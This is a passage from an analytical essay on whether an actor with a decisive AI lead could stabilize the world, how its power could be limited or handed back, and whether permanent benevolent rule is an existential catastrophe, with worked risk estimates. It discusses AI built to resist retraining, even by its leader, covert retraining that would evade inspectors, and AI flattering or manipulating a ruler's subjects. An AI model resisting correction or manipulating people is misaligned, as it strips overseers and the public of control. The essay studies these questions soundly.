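Soares thinks a small group will probably have to carry out a pivotal act, but he thinks it would be wrong for that group to decide directly how the future goes. He wants it to protect the future without imposing its own moral opinions, or those of its country or generation. If the Romans had made their morality permanent, the moral progress of the past 2,000 years would not have happened. He sees no reason to think people today have finished making progress.

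The group would first end the acute danger and then hand over the larger questions, the same two stages he recommends for the first AGI systems. It would make no lasting decisions until the time pressure had gone, and the process that took over would have to leave room for people to grow wiser. He doesn't think an immediate worldwide vote on everything would work well, because it would lock in the opinions people happen to have now.

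The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call such a period of safety and careful thought "the long reflection". Humanity would avoid irreversible choices, such as how to divide up the stars, while it worked out what it wanted. Scientists and philosophers could test ideas, change their minds and leave questions open for generations.

Soares is optimistic about this second stage. He argues that science has a good record of solving hard problems given enough time, and that anyone competent enough to solve alignment is also more likely to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. The alignment researchers he knows already take that for granted. This is encouraging, but the people who solve alignment may not be the ones who control the result, and a chief executive or president could use the researchers' work without sharing their scruples.

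Critics object that no process is neutral. As with Yudkowsky's idealized wishes, somebody has to decide at the start how it works, including what may influence people while they reflect, and those decisions express moral views. People whose principles agree about ordinary life may also disagree completely about what to do with unlimited power. Soares's defenders reply that he only wants the group not to favour its own values over everybody else's. That aim is reasonable, but the group should still expect to have some influence on the outcome and should let others examine its choices.

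An open future might also include terrible things. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most may not want to leave later generations free to cause it. A leader could permanently forbid torture and leave everything else open, but that would lock in one value. Forethought warns that a few such minimal rules might gradually lead to many more.

The long reflection would also need a very stable regime. If it took 1,000 years, a regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year would have only about a 37 per cent chance of finishing it. Somebody would have to prevent dangerous AI throughout, and probably also stop people from settling space or designing obedient successors. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* criticizes MacAskill for wanting a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could cause the lock-in it was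 meant to prevent.

The leader could reduce this danger by controlling only AI and leaving the rest of government alone. The reflection could then go on in many independent countries, and only the body that controlled AI would have to last.

### Who could make the leader let go

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several ways to keep power limited or temporary, but warns that most are untested and some could do harm. Asking who could enforce each one against a leader that had changed its mind makes them much easier to judge.

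Under shared control, several governments or institutions would each hold part of the power, for example by running a joint AI project. Like the smaller members of the entente, countries that supply the leader's chips could insist on shared control while the leader still needs them. Factories for advanced chips take years to build, and Forethought suggests that Germany and Japan, where less advanced factories are already built or planned, could strengthen their position by adding factories for the most advanced chips.

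The timing of an agreement is therefore crucial. *How to Make the Future Better* argues that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. This is a good reason to agree to share before the contest is over, because a leader that has already won has the whole pie for certain and would only lose by sharing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise says that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins.

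Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living. Elkins and his co-authors found the same predicted life expectancy for constitutions, though that doesn't make nineteen years the right length for control over AI. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, started under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in it. Negotiations for permanent agreements began after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later.

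Intelsat worked partly because the United States wanted those countries' cooperation. If a leader in AI needed no one's cooperation, an expiry date on its control would be a promise that no one could enforce. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins et al., 2007) treats executive ambition as a principal threat to constitutions and finds that wars and other crises destabilize them. A leader could easily declare a new AI emergency just before its mandate ran out.

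Renewal can also turn a short mandate into a long one. If a twenty-year mandate has a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, its holder has a 59 per cent chance of still being in power after five renewal votes. Requiring a larger majority each time, or letting only the countries under control vote, would be safer. Forethought also suggests measuring the term by the amount of computation done, since AI systems could do centuries of thinking in a few calendar years.

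The leader could instead build AI that obeys the law and refuses to serve anyone whose mandate has expired. An army run by this AI would then enforce the handover. This may be the only arrangement that could work against a leader with no human opponents left, but it relies on the same methods as lock-in. The AI must keep its goal for decades, check other systems for disloyalty, and resist anyone who tries to change it, including the leader. People might therefore be unable to correct a mistake in the rule. The rule also would not bind a leader able to secretly retrain the AI.

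Outside verification could help prevent that. Inspectors could track computing power and, if they learned to understand an AI's weights well enough, confirm that military systems would stop obeying when the term ended. But inspectors can only report a violation, and as with the Baruch Plan, someone else must be willing and able to act on the report. Verification is therefore most useful early, while other states could still respond to a warning.

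| Arrangement | Who could enforce it early on | Who could enforce it once the lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | Partners that supply chips, money or troops | Partners that hold part of the military AI themselves |
| Expiry date | Courts, voters, officials and allies | Nobody, unless the AI also obeys it |
| AI bound by law | Developers and independent testers | The AI, if the leader can't retrain it |
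| Outside verification | Rival states that can still retaliate | Nobody, unless another arrangement gives them power |

The arrangements work better together. For instance, several governments could jointly control the AI's training, inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the AI, and it could refuse orders after twenty years unless most of those governments renewed the mandate. The leader would have to accept all of this while it still needed the others.

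To give up control, the leader would also have to hand over whatever gives it power. If it restored every national government but kept the only fleet of spacecraft, it might soon control far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Forethought therefore proposes international limits on claiming resources in space, perhaps starting automatically once an intelligence explosion has begun.

Even a sincere leader might have to delay the handover if nobody had yet found a reliable defence against dangerous AI. The leader could still transfer control of the inspections to a joint body and give up its other powers. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was waiting because the danger was real or because it wanted to keep power. They could judge its motives better if it had already given up something it could not take back.

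## Whether permanent rule by a well-meaning actor is an existential catastrophe

A leader that never gives up control might still govern kindly. Suppose one person, served by obedient superintelligent AI, stops all dangerous AI development and then stays in power permanently. Everyone is alive and has what they need, and most people are content. People can complain, but no vote, court or revolt could remove the ruler or overturn a decision. If the ruler dies, an AI with the same outlook takes over.

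This world meets the first four conditions for preventing catastrophe, so whether the ruler has prevented one depends on the fifth, an acceptable result (N). People who agree on all the facts about life under the ruler may still disagree about N because they define existential catastrophe differently.

### What the definitions cover

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development. Besides extinction, he lists three types of existential risk. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that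 is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them.

If humanity can't reach technological maturity without advanced AI, a ruler who bans it forever could cause permanent stagnation. The ban would then be an existential catastrophe, even if it saved everyone and hurt nobody. A ruler who lets technology develop might instead cause a flawed realization, but only if the flaw is dismal, and a world of contented people doesn't obviously meet that standard. Bostrom gives no figure for how much potential humanity must lose before the loss is drastic.

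He still gives a reason to worry about the ruler. People may be badly confused about what is ultimately valuable, so he thinks they should preserve and improve their ability to recognize value and steer towards it. Permanent rule would leave that steering to one person.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which depends on the futures still open to it. One form is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord includes dystopias that nobody wants, that a few people force on the rest, and that most people want. Examples of the last kind include a world whose people never recognize some serious injustice and so keep committing it. On his account, then, people's contentment under a well-meaning ruler would do little to show that their world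 is not a dystopia, although "terrible" still seems a strong word for it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. Humanity is permanently disempowered when it loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and every realistic way of getting it back, even if people survive and prosper. Handing decisions to someone else isn't enough, since people may still be able to replace whoever makes them, but the subjects of a permanent ruler can't do that, however kind the ruler is. One could object that the ruler is human, so humanity still has influence through one of its members. This objection is weak because billions of other people would have no influence, though it would be much stronger if a few thousand people ruled together.

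| Account | What humanity loses in a catastrophe | Verdict on the kind ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Every human life | Not a catastrophe |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Its potential for desirable development, permanently and drastically | A catastrophe if the halt prevents technological maturity; otherwise it depends on how bad the flaw is |
| Ord, 2020 | Its long-term potential | A catastrophe if the ruler has closed off nearly all the best futures |
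| Sienicki and Sienicki | Its influence and any realistic way to regain it | A catastrophe, however pleasant life is |

### How much is lost, and whether anyone can put it right

To apply Bostrom's or Ord's account, one needs to know how far the ruler's world falls short of what humanity could have had, and whether it might still improve. The subjects can't correct the ruler, but the ruler might change course voluntarily. Let *v* be the value of the ruler's world as it stands, as a share of the best feasible future, *r* the chance that the ruler eventually puts right whatever is wrong, and *u* the value after that. If any correction comes early in a very long future, the expected value is roughly

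(1 − *r*)*v* + *ru*.

With *u* at 80 per cent, some invented values for the others give these results.

| Value as it stands | No chance of correction | 20 per cent chance | 60 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 17 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 64 per cent | 72 per cent |

If losing more than half of the best feasible value counts as a catastrophe, the outcome in the bottom row is not one, even if the ruler never changes anything. Whether the middle row is a catastrophe depends on how likely the ruler is to correct mistakes. Averages can be misleading here, because the 48 per cent in the top row combines a chance of a very good future with a chance of a nearly worthless one.

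Whether the ruler has caused a catastrophe also depends on the baseline. Suppose the ruler's world is worth 30 per cent of the best feasible future. Without the ruler, humanity would probably have kept making mistakes, with an even chance of extinction and otherwise a future worth 40 per cent, for an average of 20 per cent. If it had acted as wisely as possible, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 90 per cent, for an average of 72 per cent. The ruler has then improved humanity's actual prospects by half, but destroyed 58 per cent of the value it could have expected by acting wisely and 70 per cent of the value of the best feasible future.

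Ord mentions that humanity's potential could be measured by the best future still open to it, or by what it could expect if it followed the best possible policy, and he leaves the choice to later work. On either measure, a ruler who rescued humanity from its own folly could still have destroyed most of its potential. Someone who finds that absurd is probably comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the ruler, and by that comparison almost any rescue looks like a success.

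### Why a contented world could lose most of its value

The ruler might be making a terrible moral mistake that nobody notices. Suppose AI systems can suffer, and a trillion of them do all the work that keeps eight billion people comfortable. If they do suffer, their suffering could far outweigh the people's comfort. The people would not complain, because the mistake benefits them, and the AI systems might have no way to complain.

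A well-meaning ruler could make a permanent mistake on a major moral question without being unusually foolish. If there are ten such questions and the ruler has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of at least one permanent mistake is 40 per cent.

Democracies make such mistakes too, and some last for centuries. But people who notice a mistake in a democracy can try to persuade others one at a time. Campaigners formed a committee against the slave trade in London in 1787, and Parliament abolished the trade twenty years later. They needed a majority, and they could wait for stubborn opponents to retire or lose their seats. The ruler's subjects would have to persuade the ruler, who might never leave power.

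The ruler's world could also fall far short of the best feasible future, even without any great injustice. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. On the "no easy eutopia" view, only a narrow range of likely futures achieve most of the available value unless people make serious, coordinated efforts. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare reaching such a future to an expedition looking for an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, if the ship navigates well, or if the crew can send out smaller boats, since not everyone has to arrive. A permanent ruler might steer society very well, but would probably allow few groups to pursue a good future independently.

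The harm from a single shortfall depends on how the parts of a good future combine. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the essays, describes a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If ten factors matter, and the ruler's world has nine of them perfectly and the tenth at 5 per cent, its value is 5 per cent of the maximum, which would count as a catastrophe. If the factors were instead added with equal weight, the same world would score 90.5 per cent, which would count as close to ideal.

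The multiplying model may count too many futures as catastrophes. The critic points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have 10⁻²⁰ times the value of a near-best one. A hundred factors that each reached 63 per cent would produce that number. Nearly every future would then be a catastrophe, including most free and democratic ones, so calling permanent rule a catastrophe would no longer identify what was wrong with the ruler. The critic's main objection is that the model leaves out futures of negative value. A product of positive factors can't fall below zero, so the model would give the world with a trillion suffering AI systems a low positive score, even though that world might be worse than an empty one.

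None of this shows that great futures are very unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A ruler with superintelligent help could pursue a great future more effectively than any parliament. That would help only if the ruler wanted such a future and kept looking for it after reaching a comfortable world.

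### The kind master

Republican political philosophers would object to the ruler even if people had everything else they wanted. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that freedom is the absence of domination, not just the absence of interference. A person dominates others if he can interfere in their choices without having to answer to them. A slave with a kind master may never receive a harsh order, but he does as he likes only because the master lets him, and he has good reason to watch the master's mood. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The ruler's subjects could do that with each other but not with the ruler.

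Pettit also thinks that a law can restrict people without dominating them if they control the government that makes it. So a republican need not object to a worldwide ban on dangerous AI. A ban that people could contest and repeal might restrict them as much as the kind ruler's ban does, but the ruler would fail Pettit's test because the people under his ban don't control it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the idea that freedom depends on interference, reply that the probability of interference is what matters. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere is almost as free as anyone else. Pettit answers that a person whose freedom depends on somebody's good nature isn't really free, especially if they have to be charming to keep it. Superintelligent AI matters to this dispute because it might make the ruler's kindness extremely reliable. For example,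 the ruler could order the AI to refuse any future cruel command and any attempt to cancel the order. The ruler would then no longer have the power to be cruel, but the subjects would still live under rules they had no part in making.

Showing that permanent rule is domination does not show that it is an existential catastrophe. Through most of history, most people lived under kings, landlords, masters or husbands who had this kind of power over them, and few of us would say that their lives were worth almost nothing. A republican who says that freedom is necessary for most of what makes a life valuable would have to accept that the human past was nearly worthless. It seems easier to defend the more modest claim that domination wrongs everyone who lives under it and removes the people most likely to notice the ruler's mistakes and make the ruler fix them. The argument then depends again on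 *r*, the chance that the ruler notices and fixes those mistakes unprompted.

### Herd and cousin_it on secure power

In 2026 Seth Herd and a LessWrong contributor who writes as cousin_it debated how people would behave with this much power. They privately exchanged and strengthened drafts over about ten rounds in a month, then published the results while still disagreeing. Herd gives his full case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

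Herd thinks most people, including most powerful ones, wish others more good than harm. He thinks rulers have behaved badly because they were afraid, greedy, competing with rivals or misinformed. Many monarchs and their families risked torture and death if the monarch lost power. Advisers also lied to rulers. A Soviet regional party chief, for instance, assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, have more money than they could ever use, and be able to get an honest answer to any question. Herd questions how many galaxies one person could enjoy alone, and making everyone else rich would cost this ruler almost nothing.

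Herd also expects the ruler to improve, because people grow when they feel secure and hear honest criticism, and the ruler would have centuries of both. He suggests that secure power "purifies" rather than corrupts. He expects most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, which would give everyone freedom and wellbeing while leaving the ruler plenty of resources for pet projects.

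He estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good to very good outcomes if one person controls a superintelligence for as long as they want, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of very bad ones. He stresses that he is very uncertain and that this is not a safe plan. He thinks a small cooperative group would be better, because averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the risk from a single horrible person.

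cousin_it argues from the size of the power gap. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so what differed was the power he had over them rather than his character. Needing people's labour isn't the whole explanation, because the early United States had no need of the Native Americans and treated them terribly too. A ruler rich enough to be generous to a favourite kind of creature might not choose us, and could design something more pleasing. If the ruler did want to help us, he might do it by forcing his religion or ideology on everyone.

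cousin_it argues that honest advice from AI would not prevent this, because rulers don't want advisers who argue with them. They would ask for an AI that agreed with everything, and they would gradually lose touch with reality. cousin_it expects several rulers to be even worse than one, since those who spent resources on ordinary people would lose to those who didn't.

A commenter on the debate objected most directly to Herd's idea of moral growth, and thought a ruler would have no particular reason to seek it. People often do the hard work of improving themselves only when something feels wrong and they have run out of distractions, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. The commenter imagined giving the same power to a three-year-old who never grows up unless he asks to. The ruler's growth would also depend on the AI's own outlook. The AI might encourage him to resolve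 contradictions in his beliefs, but it could just as easily convince him that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist.

The commenter took Herd to be assuming a small, constant chance each day that the ruler asks for help becoming wiser. If that chance stayed constant, he would eventually ask. But he might first ask for some other change to his mind that made him lose interest in becoming wiser. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that he seeks real moral correction and a 4 per cent chance that he loses that interest for good. The chance that he seeks correction first is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, however long he lives.

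Herd replied that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values, and that the average person's values would produce good results if that person had enough power and intelligence. This seems to conflict with his essay, which relies heavily on the ruler becoming a better person, though he may have meant only that no fundamental change is necessary. His reply also shows that he is making two separate arguments, that a little goodwill is enough when generosity requires no sacrifice, and that security and honest advice make people wiser.

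The argument that generosity would take little of the ruler's resources seems fairly good. It explains much of cousin_it's evidence, since Leopold wanted rubber and the Americans wanted land. A ruler with automated factories in space would need neither from us. Another LessWrong post, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, supports the argument based on what an autocrat would want on reflection (CEV is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the idealized wishes described earlier). Putin probably loves adoration, but his admirers can give him that without suffering.

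A commenter on Herd's essay called this wishful thinking, arguing that people who torture and rape for small gains are evil in the ordinary sense, and that their having a motive is no reassurance. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive. That reply addresses profit, but not the pleasure some people take in having others at their mercy, which superintelligence wouldn't make any less scarce.

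The evidence for moral growth is much weaker. Herd says psychology supports it only indirectly, and he admits that everything he knows about Russian serfdom, one of his main historical examples, comes from asking AI models. The experiments described earlier are evidence against it, since leaders with more power took more from their followers even though nobody was threatening the leaders. But those leaders had money to gain, and Herd's ruler would not need any. Herd also describes the ruler taking honest advice, which conflicts with a footnote where he expects rulers to tell their AI explicitly to flatter them.

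cousin_it has more history to draw on, but all of it comes from people who lived with scarcity and rivals. One of the examples, that famines stopped when India became independent, is really evidence that governments treat people better when they have to answer to them (and it is a little too neat, since Bihar came close to famine in 1966). That does support cousin_it's general point. It can't show how someone would behave if they had nothing to gain from neglecting anybody. When Herd pressed this point, cousin_it granted that one powerful and benevolent ruler might perhaps end scarcity by giving handouts to everyone else, but thought that competition would otherwise use up whatever people produced. Nobody has direct evidence, and both of them seem to know it.

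Herd's numbers are therefore best read as a guess about comfort. He guesses that sadists are fewer than 1 per cent of humanity but overrepresented among the powerful. If they are exactly 1 per cent, his upper estimate of 10 per cent implies that they are 11 times as likely as other people to end up in control. That is plausible, but if they were 30 times as likely, the figure would be 23 per cent. His range for good outcomes leaves hardly any room for lasting mediocre ones. This depends on the ruler continuing to grow, and it is hard to believe on this evidence.

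Herd calls a world "good" if the people living in it, and many of the most thoughtful people alive today, would approve of it. He accepts that some of these worlds might be a moral tragedy compared with the best ones. When someone suggested that a ruler would want to control what people thought of him, Herd replied that an AI could make everyone admire the ruler, and that this "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". A republican would probably call that the worst thing the ruler could do, short of killing people. So even if the numbers are right, a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome in Herd's sense isn't a 90 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as Bostrom, Ord or Sienicki and Sienicki define it.

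### Whether spreading the power would be worse

Herd defends rule by one person mainly because he fears the alternative more. He still expects the first attacker to win if many people have powerful AI, and thinks defence would have to succeed against every new kind of weapon. If there were twenty kinds and defence had an independent 95 per cent chance of succeeding against each, it would succeed against all of them only 36 per cent of the time. Preventing people from building such weapons would require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that everyone was trying to avoid.

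cousin_it thinks the world's defences would improve along with the weapons. Somebody else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons would be easier for powerful states to detect. This makes Herd's twenty independent contests too pessimistic, because good defensive AI would help in all of them. But some weapons may have no affordable defence, and cousin_it concedes that the argument doesn't cover every possibility.

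Herd and cousin_it would both rather avoid either outcome, by not building superintelligence at all or by building one that acts on good values of its own. Herd later decided that their points were mostly separate and compatible, since he was warning against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world and cousin_it was warning against giving one to the elite. If that is right, the debate gives some reason to prefer a kind ruler to a world where everyone has such an AI, but it falls well short of showing that the ruler's world is acceptable.

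### Better than extinction, and still a catastrophe

Many people will think that permanent rule by a well-meaning actor would be a grave loss, and a wrong to everyone living under it, but far better than human extinction. That position is consistent, because preventing extinction wouldn't entitle the actor to rule, just as saving a child from drowning, though wonderful, doesn't entitle the rescuer to keep the child.

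*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* concedes that describing a future as a fraction of the best feasible value can hide how good it might be. Our own world, even without its harm and pain, might be worth no more than a hundred-thousandth of that value. The ruler's subjects could have long, happy lives full of friendship and music while humanity lost nearly everything it might have achieved. That would be a good result for those who care mostly about the people who actually live, but someone who cares about the total value of the future would see very little difference between losing 99.999 per cent of it and losing all of it.

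People also disagree about how reliably rule by a few would be better than extinction. One LessWrong commenter expected powerful people with obedient AI to treat most others badly, but still preferred that to AI killing everyone. Another thought such rule would by default cause enormous suffering, and cited Robespierre as a warning about what power does to people who start with good intentions. This objection doesn't apply to a ruler who is kind by definition, but people deciding whether to allow a ruler couldn't be sure of getting a kind one.

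*Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, an EA Forum post, proposes separate names for extinction and for the permanent loss of potential without extinction. Most ethical views would give priority to preventing extinction, while how much the other loss matters depends much more on a person's values. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill also treats improving the futures in which people survive as a separate aim that complements preventing extinction. A leader might do very well at one of these aims and badly at the other.

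A well-meaning ruler could lower the chance of extinction while raising the total chance of existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of extinction and, for simplicity, no other way for the future to go badly wrong. If there is also an independent 25 per cent chance that such a ruler takes permanent control in time to prevent extinction, the chance of extinction falls to 30 per cent. But if the ruler's world is itself an existential catastrophe, the total chance of existential catastrophe rises to 55 per cent, because the ruler also takes over in many worlds where humanity would have been fine.

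Some of these rulers might correct their mistakes or give up power. In this example, early stabilization replaces a 40 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, so it reduces the risk only if fewer than 40 per cent of the resulting regimes are catastrophes. If the original risk were 90 per cent, stabilization could reduce it even with much worse rulers.

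## Combining the judgements in worked estimates

A short formula combines the original risk with the risk of a catastrophic regime. Let *b* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody stabilizes, and *S* the chance that a leader successfully stops all later dangerous development, which is the product of the first four conditions (L, K, A and W). A share 1 − *N* of the resulting regimes are catastrophes. The total risk is then

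(1 − *S*) × *b* + *S* × (1 − *N*),

which is lower than *b* only if 1 − *N* is.

### Three sets of numbers

Nobody seems to have published estimates for most of these conditions, so the numbers in this table are illustrative, except the favourable value for N, which is Seth Herd's lower figure for good outcomes under one ruler. That value is generous because Herd's standard for a good outcome is weaker than avoiding existential catastrophe. Each number assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

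| Condition | Sceptical | Middling | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, a decisive lead | 0.10: theft and imitation keep leads short, and nuclear deterrents hold | 0.25: a government may merge the top projects, but weapons still take years to build | 0.60: AI research speeds up greatly and the leader keeps its models secret |
| K, control and competence | 0.40: staff notice problems late, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 | 0.60: an organization that gets this far is probably unusually capable | 0.80: weaker AI does most of the safety work in advance |
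| A, the decision to act | 0.20: leaders hold back, as the United States did before 1949 | 0.50: fear of rivals' accidents roughly balances fear of war | 0.80: the danger is obvious and the operation nearly bloodless |
| W, an intervention that works | 0.30: better algorithms soon defeat the inspectors | 0.50: detection may or may not keep up until researchers solve alignment | 0.80: researchers solve alignment within a few years |
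| N, an acceptable result | 0.40: power attracts or corrupts the wrong people | 0.60: allies win some limits on the leader while it still needs them | 0.90: secure rulers are mostly generous, as Herd expects |

The sceptical numbers give a 0.24 per cent chance of stopping all later dangerous development, and a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so with an acceptable result. The middling numbers give 3.75 and 2.25 per cent, and the favourable ones about 31 and 28 per cent.

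Two published estimates can serve as starting risks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* put it at 77 per cent. The middle column below uses an illustrative 40 per cent.

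| Estimate | Starting risk 10 per cent | Starting risk 40 per cent | Starting risk 77 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 10.1 per cent | 40.0 per cent | 77.0 per cent |
| Middling | 11.1 per cent | 40.0 per cent | 75.6 per cent |
| Favourable | 10.0 per cent | 30.8 per cent | 56.4 per cent |

For someone who starts at 10 per cent, none of the three estimates lowers the risk. Even on the favourable numbers, a tenth of the regimes are catastrophes, so the leader replaces one 10 per cent risk with another. Early stabilization greatly lowers the estimated risk only for someone who is pessimistic about AI in general but optimistic about the leader. A person can hold both views, but they need separate arguments. These totals also leave out the harm from failed attempts, which the break-even formula below includes.

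### Which condition moves the result most

Starting from the middling estimate and changing one condition at a time gives these chances of a successful and acceptable stabilization.

| Condition changed | With its sceptical value | With its favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.9 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| K | 1.5 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| A | 0.9 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| W | 1.4 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
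| N | 1.5 per cent | 3.4 per cent |

The estimate for the decisive lead affects the result most here because its range is the widest relative to its size. Doubling any factor in a product doubles the result, so the condition people are least sure of will usually change the result most.

The answer can be different for the total risk. With a starting risk of 40 per cent and N at 0.6, changing the lead has no effect, because the regimes are exactly as dangerous as what they replace. Changing N moves the total from 40.8 per cent at its sceptical value to 38.9 per cent at its favourable one. N therefore determines whether stabilization helps, and the other four conditions determine how much difference it makes. Someone with limited time should probably settle N first, since more evidence about the lead is of little use until it is clear whether a leader's success would reduce the risk.

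### If only extinction counts

Counting only extinction lowers the starting risk, because some catastrophes leave people alive. It also raises N, because a terrible ruler may still keep people alive. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points of starting risk, and that the chance of avoiding extinction under the new regime is 0.80, 0.95 or 0.99.

| Estimate | Any existential catastrophe, starting at 40 per cent | Extinction only, starting at 30 per cent |
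|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 40.0 per cent | 30.0 per cent |
| Middling | 40.0 per cent | 29.1 per cent |
| Favourable | 30.8 per cent | 21.1 per cent |

On the middling numbers, stabilization goes from useless to slightly helpful, although nothing about the world has changed. The favourable numbers remove 23 per cent of the broader risk and 30 per cent of the extinction risk. A stricter definition has the opposite effect. If someone counts nearly all permanent rule as a catastrophe, and so puts N at 0.2, the middling total rises to 41.5 per cent.

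### When the conditions are linked

Multiplying average values treats the conditions as independent, but the size of the lead affects most of the other conditions. A leader that is far ahead has more time to make its AI safe and less to fear from acting, but it is harder to restrain afterwards.

Suppose that half of all decisive leads are narrow and half are overwhelming, with these illustrative values.

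| Kind of lead | K | A | W | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Overwhelming | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The averages are the same as in the middling estimate, but the correct results differ. The chance of stopping all later dangerous development rises from 3.75 to 5.35 per cent, because overwhelming leads succeed far more often. The chance of an acceptable success barely rises, from 2.25 to 2.32 per cent. Nearly all the extra successes at stopping development are catastrophic, and the chance of such an outcome doubles from 1.5 to 3 per cent. With a starting risk of 40 per cent, the total risk of catastrophe is now 40.9 per cent, so stabilization does some harm, although it looked harmless on the averages.

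Control is also linked to the starting risk. If the leader can control its AI, alignment is probably fairly easy, so other people's AI is less likely to cause a disaster. The leader may therefore be most likely to succeed in worlds where the starting risk is lowest. In the favourable estimate, suppose the starting risk is 40 per cent on average but only 25 per cent in the worlds where the leader succeeds. The total risk then falls to 35.4 per cent rather than 30.8, which halves the benefit. The link is weaker if most of the danger comes from people misusing AI that works as intended.

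### The multiple-stage fallacy

Small products like these may also reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and thought Trump had at best an even chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's reasoning then implied a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

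Arbital allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The mistake was in the estimates for the later stages, because if Trump had won four times, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver thought. Even people who know they should assume the earlier stages have happened find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for events they are only imagining. They may also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and a motivated sceptic can always add another stage to lower the estimate.

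Yudkowsky advised people never to reason this way. One of his examples of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that in his first version the "other reasons" for failure added up to a 75 per cent chance. He still thought the method was better than guessing the final answer directly. Businesses, for example, use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it works fairly well. That is a good defence of the method in general, but businesses can measure how many people complete each step, and nobody has data on how often leaders use a decisive lead in AI.

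### The objection to Carlsmith

Carlsmith estimated AI risk by multiplying six probabilities. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people could build highly capable AI that plans and understands power, an 80 per cent chance that they would have strong incentives to do so, and a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive. He then gave a 65 per cent chance that some of these systems would seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage, a 40 per cent chance that this would grow until nearly all of humanity was permanently disempowered, and a 95 per cent chance that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 per cent.

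Soares objected that people who try to look reasonably uncertain push the probability of each step towards one half. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5 per cent and three to 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent fell between them. Soares tried both versions and got 77 per cent from three steps but 69 per cent from six. Similarly, one reviewer in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gave six answers that multiplied to 0.4 per cent, when he would have guessed a couple of per cent.

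Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a version with three premises, which also came to about 5 per cent, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six. He had also reversed the argument to estimate the chance that things go well. Soares thought this didn't help, because any one of several things going right was still enough for survival. He suggested also trying an argument in which survival needs several things together. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. If the probabilities of these are 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent.

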